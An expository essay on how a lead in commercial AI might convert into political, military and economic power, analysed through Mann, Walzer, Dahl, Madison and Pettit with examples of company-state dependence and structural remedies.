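# How a lead in commercial AI can turn into political, military and economic power

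## What it means for an AI lead to turn into power

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete first for customers. They sell access to systems that write text and software, answer questions and do office work, and a company with a better system can expect to win more business. The same systems also have uses in war, policing, public administration and political persuasion. The leading company, or the country it operates from, may therefore gain power in those fields without having competed for it. Scholars and policy analysts disagree about how much power a commercial lead can bring and who would end up holding it.

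A *frontier company* is one that develops the most capable AI models of its time. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the American think tank Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the firms that drive most of the innovation. Their main product is the *general-purpose model*, a single AI system that people can use for many unrelated tasks, civilian and military. According to Segal, Anthropic's model Claude, which programmers and office workers use every day, also supported American military operations in Iran.

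A *capability lead* is the margin by which one developer's systems outperform those of its rivals. Analysts measure it in performance or in time. Quartz, citing an annual survey of the field, reported that Anthropic's best model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor in March 2026. Measured in time, that lead is the number of months the competitor would need to reach the same level. The time measure is probably more useful for judging what the leader could do before the competitor catches up.

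A *domain* is an area of social life with its own good to distribute and its own standard for distributing it (the philosopher Michael Walzer calls it a sphere). Medicine distributes care, which most people think should go to the sick. Democratic politics distributes office, which should go to whoever wins the vote. *Conversion* is using an advantage in one domain to gain an advantage in another. A company converts its economic advantage when it spends its profits on electing friendly legislators, but not when it spends them on a better model.

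### Four kinds of power and the routes between them

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann traced power to four sources. Ideological power, which churches and nationalist movements have wielded, rests on the human need for meaning and shared norms. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume goods. Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, which in Mann's scheme only a state can do. Mann first defined military power as concentrated coercion, then in a 2012 preface as "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence". He changed the wording because coercion can also be non-military, as when an employer threatens to dismiss workers.

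Most sociologists treat armed force as part of the state's power. Mann separated the two after he came to see the nuclear arms race as another rivalry between great powers, while many of his friends on the left saw it as a struggle between capitalism and communism. The separation is useful for AI because a company might acquire means of violence without governing anyone, or shape a country's laws without commanding any soldiers. The British East India Company had both military and political power. Mann lists its private army among the forces largely outside state control, and Singh and Reuel (2025) write in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that by the nineteenth century the company had its own structure of government and collected taxes.

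In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, an exposition of Mann's theory, G. William Domhoff argues that holders of one kind of power can turn it into any other. He compares power to energy, which changes form and has no form more basic than the rest. He gives the example of late medieval merchants, who lent kings the money to raise larger armies, which then fought partly to win markets. Such exchanges aren't automatic, though. Mann stresses that the networks of people around each source of power have rarely coincided. Someone powerful in one network has to find a way into another, and the people already there may well resist.

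For a company that leads in AI, four such routes come up most often.

A company with large revenues can gain political influence by funding candidates and hiring lobbyists, and legislators who understand the technology poorly will also come to it for advice. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counted 5 AI-related witnesses at hearings of the US Congress in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of these witnesses rose from 13 to 37 per cent, making it the largest group, while academics' share fell to 15 per cent. Testimony lets a company make its case, but Congress may not do what the company wants.

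Skill at programming can become cyber power. A model that finds and repairs faults in software can also find the faults that let an attacker in, because both tasks require the same understanding of code. A firm that trains a model to sell to programmers may therefore build, perhaps without intending to, something a military command would want. Mann's vocabulary fits this case less well than the others. He would count a break-in as military power only if it serves lethal force, for instance by disabling an air defence before a raid, so one that only copies documents may not qualify.

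A company whose chatbot has many users can influence public opinion, because it can slant the answers they get when they ask about a candidate or a war. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list censorship, disinformation and the selection of what people see among the ways whoever controls such a channel could shape what a population believes. They class this influence as a form of power separate from economic, political and military power. It corresponds roughly to Mann's ideological source of power.

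Finally, economic weight can make a state dependent on a company. Governments and industries that run on a company's models, chips or data centres cannot easily do without them, and Stead and Hobbs expect such a supplier to be able to dictate terms and resist regulation. Segal thinks that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Singh and Reuel point to Singapore, where the technology industry as a whole produced 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024. A government that relies this heavily on an industry has to take even an unspoken threat to relocate seriously.

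### Private money and a military technology

None of these routes is unique to AI. Oil companies and newspaper owners have used several of them. The question is more pressing for AI because private firms lead in a technology of military importance. This reverses the pattern of the last half-century, when, as Segal notes, public funding and research drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet.

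In his third volume, Mann writes that modern science creates great techniques of power but usually places them at the service of others. His example is nuclear power, which scientists invented but the holders of economic, political and military power controlled. Scientists at a frontier AI company also work in the service of others, but they serve a business that owns the result and decides whom to sell it to. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and private owners hold most of the world's large AI computing clusters. Companies also have knowledge that governments lack. Developers of several of the largest models no longer disclose how many parameters they have or how long the training took.

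Private investment in AI in the United States far exceeds federal spending. Segal puts federal research and development in AI outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The gap is wider in newer figures. Stanford HAI puts US private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, and federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, so one year of private investment was about fourteen times as large as twelve years of federal contracts and grants. In May 2026 the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House budget document, gave the federal request for AI research in fiscal 2026 as $2.8 billion. That total includes the Department of War and its research agency DARPA, while Segal's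 $3.3 billion excludes defence, so the lower figure should not be read as a cut.

The two sides of the ratio do not measure the same activity, because private investment pays for data centres and sales staff as well as research. Segal's public figure also omits the Pentagon. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a new programme in the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which received nothing in the previous two years. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the same White House proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 per cent cut to research outside defence. Congress may not grant these requests, but the $1.5 trillion proposed for defence is about five times the private AI investment of 2025. The US government has so far left the frontier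 to companies, but it has the money to compete there and could decide to do so.

Private investment in China came to only $12.4 billion in 2025, but Quartz adds that this greatly understates the country's spending, since government guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls its relationship with the companies, even where their interests diverge from its own. The private sector's lead over the state is therefore mainly an American phenomenon. It matters so much because the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, measured by the performance of its chip clusters.

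### Who holds the power, and how they came by it

"Concentration of power" can refer to three situations, and people who worry about one of them often propose remedies that would make another worse.

AI may concentrate power in a company's chief executive. Chief executives normally depend on a board, senior managers and staff who can refuse or resign, but Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could take over much of the work that gives those people leverage. The same can happen in a government. A head of state has always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and officials, any of whom might refuse an order, and AI systems that carry out orders directly would weaken that check too. A rule that moves control of the strongest models from companies to the state guards against a chief executive gaining this power, but it may help a head of state gain it.

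The remaining possibility is an alliance between companies and states. Singh and Reuel argue that each side can strengthen or weaken the other, which gives four combinations, and they object to treating the relationship as a contest that only one can win. States can strengthen AI firms by subsidising them and shielding them from antitrust law, or weaken them by fining them and restricting their access to chips and electricity. Companies can strengthen states by supplying surveillance tools and weapons, or weaken them by withholding information and lobbying against regulation. A state and a company can do several of these things at once. For example, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while US forces were using Claude.

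*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional scenario about an alliance between an AI company and the US government. In 2029 a company called Apex AI sets off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Fearing China, the government merges American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and advisory systems. When the president proposes to block one of Apex's mergers, the council generates economic models that predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to. The scenario shows why it can be hard to tell, even with all the facts, whether a company has captured a government or a government has absorbed a company,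 though it isn't evidence of how likely either outcome is.

It also blurs a useful distinction between deliberate seizure and gradual drift. In a seizure, someone uses AI to take control of an institution in breach of its rules, for instance through a coup by automated forces that obey one official and ignore the law. Drift can disenfranchise people without anyone intending it. 80,000 Hours observes that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work productively and pay taxes. That reason would fade if AI companies came to supply most of the revenue. Mann draws a similar distinction between power that works by command and power that spreads without commands, as market pressure does.

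Stead and Hobbs describe leads that build up gradually, leads that open rapidly through an intelligence explosion, and leads that someone gains at once by hacking or commandeering another's systems. Only the last kind has to involve a seizure. How fast a lead develops is a separate question from whether it was seized, because a company can pull ahead very fast by honest work and a conspirator can take years.

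The distinction between seizure and drift matters mostly for remedies. A legislature can outlaw a coup and a court can identify the culprits, but drift has no single moment at which to intervene, and each step along the way may be legal and even popular. Wealth that accumulates by drift also makes a later seizure easier. Companies are still far from either, since according to 80,000 Hours none earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's GDP.

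### Five positions

One school, which draws on Walzer, would let a company grow as rich as the market allows but stop it from using that wealth to gain power in politics, defence or any other domain. Others doubt that such barriers can hold and want to divide power among many holders who can check one another. A third group fears that a leading AI company could pull so far ahead that no state could control it. A fourth expects the state to prevail, because it has the laws and the armies, and fears instead what a government could do once it commands the companies' systems. Sceptics question the premise that all four groups share, and argue that commercial leads in AI are short-lived and give companies little power in other domains.

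## The case for keeping advantages inside their own domain

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, made the fullest case for barriers between domains in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) and the essay "Liberalism and the Art of Separation" (1984). He was writing about money and political power, but his theory is useful for AI because it separates two complaints that people often confuse: that a company is too far ahead of its rivals, and that its lead brings it things it should have to earn in some other way.

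### A standard for each good

Walzer writes about what he calls social goods, the things that people in a society value and distribute among themselves, such as money, medical care, public office, honour and love. People create these goods together and give them meanings, and Walzer argues that the right way to distribute a good follows from what it means to them. Affection, for example, is a good reason to marry someone, but Reiner (2025) points out in *Walzer and Justice* that appointing someone to public office out of affection is nepotism.

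The book uses three main standards: free exchange, desert and need. Commodities go to whoever will pay for them, prizes to those who deserve them and medical care to the sick. Walzer denies that any one standard suits every good. He disagrees with John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) proposed general principles for distributing the few goods that everyone needs whatever their plans in life. Walzer doubts that there is one set of goods that everyone needs. Even bread means different things in different places, and people whose gods demanded that bread be burned might not treat it mainly as food.

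Walzer accepts large inequalities within a domain. A manufacturer may grow very rich by selling things people want, and a persuasive politician may win one election after another. Walzer calls it a *monopoly* when one person or a few hold most of a good, and he doesn't mind it if they got the good by the standard appropriate to it. He objects to *dominance*, where people who have one good can get many others merely because they have it. In a society where money is dominant, the rich also get better treatment from doctors, judges and ministers.

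Michael Walzer's rule against dominance is that nobody should receive one good merely because they hold another, without regard to the meaning of the good they receive. The rule still lets one person hold both goods. A rich woman may become a senator if voters choose her for her views, but not if she buys the seat.

Walzer calls a breach of the rule tyranny, a term he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal thought that people owe love to charm, fear to strength and belief to learning, and that it is tyranny to demand by one means what only another can earn. By this definition, a strong man is a tyrant if he expects others to believe him because he is strong, and so is an executive who expects a say in foreign policy because his product sells well, even if neither breaks a law or hurts anyone. *spheres of justice 3* (2019), a blogger's notes on Walzer's book,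 quotes him describing such a conversion as invading a sphere "where another company of men and women properly rules". Walzer applies the charge to governments too, arguing that politicians may keep political power by being persuasive but become tyrants when they use it to get other goods.

Walzer calls the aim *complex equality*, a condition in which no one's standing in one domain can undercut a citizen's standing in another. He contrasts it with *simple equality*, in which everyone has the same amount of some important good, usually money. Simple equality would not last, because people who start with equal sums will spend, save and trade until they are unequal again. Arneson, in *Against "Complex Equality"*, compares this to an argument by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. If basketball fans each freely pay a little to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, he ends up far richer than they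 are, and only continual interference could prevent it. Walzer feared that a state powerful enough to interfere that much would become tyrannical. Under complex equality, people can have very unequal fortunes, provided the rich cannot buy political office, acquittal or a place at university.

Walzer relies on *blocked exchanges* to secure this. These are laws and customs that stop people from trading one good for another, and his list includes votes, public office, criminal justice and exemption from military service. During the American Civil War, a drafted man could pay $300 to stay at home. The public anger this caused fits Walzer's view that Americans already believed people should not be able to buy their way out of the duty to fight. His example of George Pullman, a manufacturer of railway cars, is closer to the modern technology company. Pullman built a town around his factory and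 tried to run his workers' lives as he ran his machines. Although he had earned his position in the market, the courts and the public refused to let him use it to govern.

In the 1984 essay, Walzer describes liberalism as an art of drawing such lines. The best known divides church from state. Liberals drew most of their lines to keep the state out of religion, scholarship and trade. Walzer thinks they stopped too early, because they paid much less attention to how private wealth can bring power outside the market, including over the state. Someone who accepts his argument can favour a free market in AI and still want firm limits on what AI companies do outside it.

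### Ten companies or one contained company

Monopoly and dominance call for different remedies. Suppose a court split the leading AI company into ten, each with the same models and a tenth of the customers. This would end the monopoly, but AI capability would still be a dominant good if it brought its holders influence over elections and armies. Any of the ten successors could seek that influence, and they could pool their money to lobby for rules that suited them all. Now suppose the legislature instead left the company whole but barred it from turning its lead into political or military influence. The company would still be far ahead of its rivals and might charge high prices, but politicians and generals would not be indebted to it.

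Walzer generally prefers attacking dominance to breaking up monopolies, because he thinks that breaking a monopoly over a dominant good often only moves the contest elsewhere. If everyone had the same income, the advantage would pass to those with more talent or better schooling. Similarly, if every company had the same model, the advantage would probably pass to whoever had the most chips to run it on.

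Monopoly and dominance are harder to separate in AI than in Walzer's examples. *FuturICT* (van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues, 2012) explains that people seek a monopoly over a good to exploit its dominance. A rich donor is useful to a candidate even if there are many other rich donors, but a company that offers a ministry a unique military capability has a strong bargaining position only because nobody else can supply it. Splitting that company would give the ministry another supplier. This would do much to stop the company from gaining power through bargaining, even if it did little to stop it from gaining power through spending. The case for leaving a monopoly intact and policing only its use outside its own domain is therefore weaker for AI than for a fortune.

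### Three steps across the map

Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year selling an AI assistant to office workers, who pay for it because it saves them time. The company gets this money by free exchange. If it deceived its customers or bought up every competitor, it would be doing wrong within the market, where competition and consumer law can deal with it. However rich the company is, it has not yet used its advantage outside the market.

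The company then spends $200 million on a national election. Buying votes would plainly cross into politics, and democracies already forbid it, but the company is more likely to buy advertising. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who reviewed Walzer's book for The New York Review of Books in April 1983, observed that wealth influences American politics mainly through the purchase of television time. Those who want to limit campaign spending say that money should not buy office, and their opponents reply that limits would violate free speech and the right to property. Candidates are supposed to win by persuasion, and advertisements do persuade people, but the company can address millions of voters only because it sold a lot of software. That is no reason for voters to hear more from it than from anyone else about who should govern. By Walzer's rule the company has probably crossed the boundary,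 though many people would sincerely deny it.

Expertise, like money, can give a company political influence. One of its engineers may testify to a legislature about how AI models fail, and the legislators may follow her advice because she knows more than they do. This keeps the company's advantage inside its own domain, since knowing a subject is a good reason to be believed about it. The company would be converting its advantage into power in another domain if the legislators also deferred to it on taxation because they had come to depend on it.

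In the third step, the company finds that its newest model can break into almost any computer network and that no other company has anything comparable. It offers the model to the defence ministry. An army should choose its tools by how well they help it defend the country, so a ministry that buys the best one is applying its own standard, as a hospital does when it buys the best scanner. The company may make a fortune from the sale without crossing any boundary between domains. Any wrong it does must lie in influence it gains beyond the sale.

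An AI company might ask a ministry that depends on its model to have an antitrust case against the company dropped, or to give it a permanent seat on the committee that plans military operations. Those decisions belong to prosecutors and to commanders who answer to elected ministers. The company would get its way only because the ministry cannot do without its model, and so would be converting a commercial advantage into legal or military influence. Officials who fear losing access could also drop the case without being asked. Republican theory counts exposure to another's unchecked power as domination, so on that view the dependence would be objectionable even before anyone acted on it. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, interprets complex equality itself as equal freedom from domination.

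Conditions of use are harder to classify. Sellers can normally decide what they will sell, and a company that refuses to supply its model for assassinations gains nothing from the ministry by refusing. But when the army has no other supplier, the company's conditions partly determine what the army can do, and most people would leave that decision to an elected government. Walzer's rule helps identify the difficulty, which is that a contract clause that would be an ordinary term of sale if there were ten suppliers can be close to a veto when there is only one.

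### When a domain invites the company in

Walzer worried about people using money to gain advantages in other domains, but technology companies often enter those domains because people there want their skills. *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) extends his theory to cover this. It proposes adding a digital sphere, in which the main good is digital products and expertise, distributed according to a form of merit. Big technology companies earned their advantage there at least partly by making things that worked, though Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that some of their success also came from manipulating customers and buying up small rivals. An advantage earned by merit is legitimate in the sphere where the company earned it, but becomes a sphere transgression when the company uses it to gain a dominant position in medicine, education or government.

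During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built a system that let phones warn people who had been near an infected person. It protected users' privacy well, but it also gave the two companies a role in managing an epidemic that no voter or health authority had assigned to them in advance. Stevens and colleagues use the case to argue that privacy law does not stop this kind of expansion and can help it, since a company that complies with the law has one less obstacle. They also find market power alone an inadequate explanation, because hospitals and schools work with technology companies partly for expertise they lack themselves.

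Expertise is becoming a dominant good, on this account, because people expect digital technology to solve so many problems, from shortages of nurses and teachers to the environmental damage caused by farming. Demand for the technology comes from within the domains as well as from the companies. Ministers decide that public bodies are bad at building software, and managers invite in a private supplier. Stevens and colleagues think this demand deserves as much scrutiny as the companies' sales efforts. They're right, but the point makes the theory harder to apply. Pullman imposed himself on his workers, whereas a health service that hands its records to a company may have sound medical reasons, or may simply be short of money. The invitation alone doesn't show that the health service was applying its domain's own standard.

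Stevens and colleagues object to the newcomers for two reasons. Companies may lack the medical, legal or teaching expertise that should guide decisions in a domain, and they do not answer to the public as public bodies do. Both objections concern who makes the decisions, so they don't rule out a company that only supplies a tool. Google does more than supply tools to schools. It also gives certificates to schools that use its products outstandingly well and trains teachers to use them, which gives it some say in how children learn.

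They also worry that digital technology brings values such as efficiency and standardisation, which may displace the domain's own values even if the company seeks no power. Rannisto and Lehtiniemi (2026), in *AI Redefining Societies*, illustrate this with software that predicts risks to social workers' clients. The software represents a client as a set of past events, and its predictions rest on the assumption that people with similar histories will have similar futures. A social worker talks to the client and allows that he may change. Using the software may well be a loss for social work, but it isn't conversion in the sense used here, because no one has gained power over anyone. Social services could do the same damage with a badly designed program of their own.

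The same two researchers describe a domain that adopted the technology on its own terms. Prisoners in Finland do data work for AI companies, and prison officials decide who takes part by asking whether the work will help with rehabilitation. The arrangement may look at first like exploitation by the industry, but officials regard it as a way of keeping prison life close to life outside. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, is likewise building a recommendation system that aims at diversity and lets users see and control how it uses their data. Both examples come from a conference session and a country with strong public institutions, so they are weak evidence of what happens elsewhere. They show that a domain can use AI without giving up its own standard, and that an institution's ability to set terms matters as much as the supplier's intentions. Influence can also run in the opposite direction.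 Stevens and colleagues cite work by Ortolani on Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and brought legal expertise and values into a technology firm.

A separate digital sphere may not exist, as Stevens and colleagues acknowledge. Digital technology may be better understood as a layer that runs through every domain. They keep the idea of a digital sphere because it helps in seeing the problem, but they don't claim to have settled the question. The doubt is even greater for a general-purpose model. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because Walzer's rule prohibits someone from getting a good merely because they hold another, whatever that other good is and wherever it came from. Applying the rule to a company that wants influence over an army requires knowing how a country should decide military questions, but not which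 domain AI belongs to.

An older application of Walzer's ideas concerns information instead of companies. Van den Hoven and colleagues argue that people willingly share medical records for medical purposes but object when an employer or a mortgage lender uses them. The harm comes from moving the information from one setting to another, even if it was never secret. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the corresponding ideal *contextual integrity*, which means that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. An AI assistant makes this ideal harder to uphold because users tell one company about their illnesses, their jobs and their politics in the same place. Rules about information are easier to state than rules about influence, since an auditor can more easily check whether a lender obtained a medical file than why an official dropped a case.

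### Whether anyone shares the meanings

Walzer derives the boundaries from what goods mean to the members of a society. Dworkin thought this could not work because Americans do not share the meanings Walzer attributes to them. Their governments pay for medical research and for some care of the old and poor, which suggests that medicine should go to those who need it, but Americans have also always let the rich buy better care than the poor receive. If people agreed on what medicine means, they would not argue so bitterly about who should pay for it. Dworkin wrote that justice is "our critic not our mirror", and he thought that even if people did agree, a theory based on their agreement would be worthless as criticism, since it would have to count a caste system as just wherever people accepted caste.

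Walzer answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that July. He distinguished people who disagree within one tradition from people from radically different traditions. Americans who argue about racial quotas in hiring all appeal to the idea that offices should go to the qualified, but disagree about how to interpret it. He compared the social critic to Dworkin's own ideal judge, who decides hard cases by working out the principles behind a country's existing laws. Critics can condemn their society from within, for example by pointing out that its offices are for sale although its members believe they should not be.

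In his rejoinder, Dworkin asked what makes one interpretation of a tradition better than another. One could read the American record on medicine as following a principle of need with some lapses, a market principle with some exceptions, or a deliberate mixture of the two. Dworkin's ideal judge chooses among the interpretations that fit the record by asking which is closest to what justice really requires. Walzer can't choose this way, because he denies that any standard of justice is independent of a society's own understandings.

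Reiner defends Walzer by looking for agreement at a deeper level than policy. Americans disagree about how to distribute medical care, but nearly all of them want to live long and avoid pain. Not every society has valued these things so highly. Achilles, for example, chose a short and glorious life. Anyone who wants to treat medicine as a commodity must therefore show that this is compatible with the value Americans put on a long life. The defence shows that people who disagree about policy can share a value, but it doesn't settle the policy, because a believer in markets also wants to live long and thinks that markets produce better medicine. Dworkin seems to have the stronger argument. Mullenix (1984) similarly concludes in *The Limits of Complex Equality* that Walzer takes too little account of social diversity and offers no clear method for resolving conflicts.

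The damage to the case about AI is limited, because most of the goods at stake predate AI. Americans have settled views about selling verdicts or letting a contractor command troops, even though they have none about what AI capability means. The theory is reliable in such extreme cases but unreliable in intermediate ones, such as disputes over campaign advertising or a supplier's contract terms, where companies mostly operate. In those cases, an argument for a boundary needs support from something more general than custom, such as the claim that citizens should have roughly equal influence over their government. Dworkin's approach allows such claims, and a person who rejects Walzer's account of meaning can still agree that most of the exchanges he lists should be blocked.

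Walzer's theory gives less guidance when one country uses a lead in AI against another, because he wrote about how members of a political community should share goods. Two rival states have no common understanding of what military power is for, or at least none detailed enough to yield a standard. Walzer also thought that societies should be changed by interpreting the values their members already share, which makes it awkward to condemn a country whose citizens accept that the ruling party should direct its companies.

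### Winning everywhere by the rules

Even perfect boundaries between domains would not guarantee equality, because the same people might win in every domain by its own standard. Walzer bets that this will not happen, and Reiner reports that Walzer calls this a "democratic wager". Because human talents vary, he sees little reason to think that people who are good at making money will also be the best artists, the most persuasive speakers and the most compassionate friends. Walzer concedes that people in a capitalist society can convert their advantages in subtle and indirect ways, so that hierarchies of class and race persist across domains. He still expects the variety of talents and goods to work against a single ruling group.

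A general-purpose model makes this a worse bet, because one product can combine abilities that Walzer expected to find in different people. If one company's model were the best at diagnosing illness, drafting laws, teaching children and finding weaknesses in enemy networks, the hospital, the ministry, the school and the army could each choose it for its merits in their own domain. An observer who examined each choice separately would find nothing to object to. But the company would have become the main supplier to all of them, and a threat to withdraw would affect every domain at once.

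A defender of Walzer can reply that supplying a domain is different from ruling it. The firm that makes a hospital's scanners does not decide whom the doctors treat, and perhaps a company that supplies its AI need not either. This reply is reasonable while the hospital's staff can judge the model's recommendations and replace the model. It becomes weaker as they come to rely on recommendations they can't check. A rule against conversion would then need a limit on how many domains one company may serve, such as structural separation, which bars a firm from owning businesses in two specified markets. Such a limit would restrict companies that had done nothing wrong by Walzer's own test. The problem may also be smaller if different companies lead in different uses, or if no company leads for long.

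### Who guards the boundary

In practice, the state will have to enforce blocked exchanges. Arneson notes that Walzer rejected simple equality because he feared the power a state would need to maintain it. Walzer's own proposal may carry the same danger. Officials would have to decide which donations, contracts and partnerships to prohibit. They could use that authority against companies that annoyed them, and companies would have a strong incentive to try to gain control of it.

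The state needs less power to ban particular kinds of exchange than to equalise incomes. Keeping everyone's income equal would mean correcting millions of ordinary transactions every year, whereas stopping the sale of votes means prohibiting one kind of transaction and prosecuting those who attempt it. Democracies have long done this without becoming tyrannies. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because the doubtful cases outnumber the clear ones and the enforcer would need to know a good deal about what companies and agencies have privately agreed.

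Defence is the hardest domain in which to contain an advantage, because the state is a party to disputes over military models. In an election it can referee between a company and the voters, though the incumbents have a stake in the result. A ministry that wants unrestricted use of a model has an interest in describing the company's conditions as interference in national policy. If it threatens the company's unrelated business to make it give way, the ministry is itself using power from one domain to gain it in another. Once it has the model, the ministry may also be tempted to use it outside defence, for instance to watch political opponents.

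Walzer applies his rule to the state too. He regards political power as the most dangerous good, because whoever holds it can interfere in every other domain. He therefore wants constitutional checks on the officials who enforce the boundaries between domains. Those checks depend on courts, legislatures, companies and citizens having enough power of their own to resist a government that ignores the checks.

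## The case for spreading power among many holders

Other thinkers are concerned mainly with whether anyone can check a person, company or government that holds an advantage, and less with which domain the advantage came from.

In a hypothetical country, one company's AI model reads scans and plans treatment in most hospitals, and handles benefit claims and correspondence in most ministries. The company won these contracts fairly and charges modest prices. Its directors want to help and have never threatened anyone. But they could end the service at a month's notice, and the hospitals would need two years to move to another supplier.

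### Ambition against ambition

James Madison, a leading drafter of the US Constitution, made the classic argument for dividing power in an essay of February 1788. Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but Founders Online's *The Federalist No. 51* finds the evidence for Madison stronger. Madison doubted that a written rule could keep the legislature, the executive and the courts within their limits. He wanted officials in each branch to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. An official who wants to keep her powers will defend her office against encroachment, so the arrangement doesn't depend on her being virtuous. Madison saw this rivalry as an additional precaution, with elections remaining the main control on government.

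Madison thought that people used rival interests in this way throughout human affairs, "private as well as public", so it is fair to apply his argument to a company. A competing AI developer has a motive to resist the hospitals' supplier because it wants the contracts, but it lacks the means if its model is much worse or the hospitals can't switch in time. Rivals also have no motive to resist each other when their interests coincide. If every AI company wanted weaker liability rules, none would oppose another's lobbying for them.

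Madison also wanted officials in each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, because their independence would otherwise be "merely nominal". A ministry that cannot pay benefits without an AI company's model is in a similar position when it has to regulate that company. It has the legal power to act, but its officials know that a dispute could leave them without the model.

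The company's good intentions would not have reassured Madison. He argued that an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary monarch, would give minorities only a "precarious security", because it could side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. He preferred a society divided into so many interests that an oppressive majority would rarely form. By his reasoning, the country in the example should worry less about the directors' character than about whether anyone could stop them.

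### When one advantage brings the others

Madison's argument works only if different people hold the powers that are supposed to balance each other. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Who Governs?* (1961), tested whether this was true of New Haven, Connecticut, by studying who made the city's decisions on party nominations, schools and urban redevelopment. Until about 1840, a few old families had the wealth, the education, the leading church positions and the public offices. Dahl calls this *cumulative inequality*, because someone who was much better off in one respect was usually better off in almost all the others. Manufacturers then replaced these families as the city's wealthiest people. Later, politicians from immigrant families, with little money or social standing, won office because voters liked them, and could then hand out city jobs.

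New Haven was still unequal in the 1950s. The fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's property. But Dahl found that business leaders had only limited direct influence on the city's decisions, and none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed hinted at a secret ruling group. He calls this condition *dispersed inequality*, meaning that every resource was unequally distributed but different people had the most of each.

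Spreading power protects citizens partly by making it harder for leaders to control public opinion. Dahl reasoned that leaders who agree with one another can pool their resources and shape what the public wants, whereas leaders who disagree have to compete for support, which gives citizens other sources of information. He didn't claim that this amounted to political equality. The American Prospect's *Model City* describes his answer as upbeat, but Domhoff and other scholars disputed it. Dahl also studied only one city, New Haven, while an AI company can operate in a hundred countries at once.

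Dahl was describing a city, but his distinction suggests a rule for companies. A lead in AI is dangerous if it gives the same people money, expertise, an audience and a hold over ministries, as birth once did for New Haven's old families. It is less dangerous if other groups keep resources that the company lacks. In the hospital example, doctors have the public's trust and elected politicians have votes. But hospitals could not treat patients without the model, and that dependence could outweigh both.

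Power can also be spread among several holders who don't check one another. Dahl describes a pattern in which separate leaders each control one area of policy and leave the others alone as long as their aims don't conflict. They rarely appeal to the public, and their policies serve mainly themselves and their followers. New Haven worked this way before 1953. If one AI company supplied the hospitals, another the army and a third the schools, the country would have three powerful suppliers, but none would check the others.

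### The doorkeeper

Philip Pettit, a philosopher who has revived the republican idea of liberty, would say the hospitals have a complaint even if the company never withdraws anything. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) develops his view from the weaknesses of two older ones. Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. For Berlin, freedom requires every option to be open, including those a person doesn't want to take.

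Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he never does, people go through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this *standby control*, and freedom as he defines it, *non-domination*, requires that no one have it. Roman republicans likewise held that a slave with a kind master was unfree. Prospect's *Just freedom* recounts a modern example, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband denies her nothing, but she has her liberties only as long as he is willing to indulge her.

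The company in the example is a doorkeeper, and its power is objectionable because the hospitals have no other provider to turn to. Its defenders might reply that ending a service isn't interference, since a shop that closes does its customers no wrong. But Pettit counts workers as dominated when an employer may dismiss them at will, even though dismissal only ends a voluntary arrangement. The shop's case is different because its customers can buy elsewhere.

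In Pettit's account, domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how easily the other party could interfere. A long notice period, heavy penalties for withdrawal or a rival ready to take over would all reduce the company's control. A sincere promise would do much less, because the company could easily break it. Pettit doesn't require equal wealth. He would allow some people private aeroplanes, provided that everyone can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A health minister who softens her criticism of the company because her hospitals depend on it fails this test. The test would allow the company to remain large and rich if she no longer had reason to fear it.

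Someone who judges arrangements only by their outcomes might find nothing wrong with this one if the company were certain never to withdraw, because patients would be exactly as healthy as they would be with a guaranteed right to the service. In practice nobody can be certain, since directors retire and investors sell their shares. Someone focused on outcomes would count those risks and might ask for the same safeguards as Pettit. They would still disagree with him if the risk were tiny and the safeguard expensive, for example if keeping a second system ready meant closing several wards. Even then, Pettit's theory gives the country a reason to pay for independence, though it doesn't settle whether that reason outweighs the loss of the wards. Pettit accepts that other values exist but thinks non-domination alone can guide a just state, which seems too strong a claim in a case like this.

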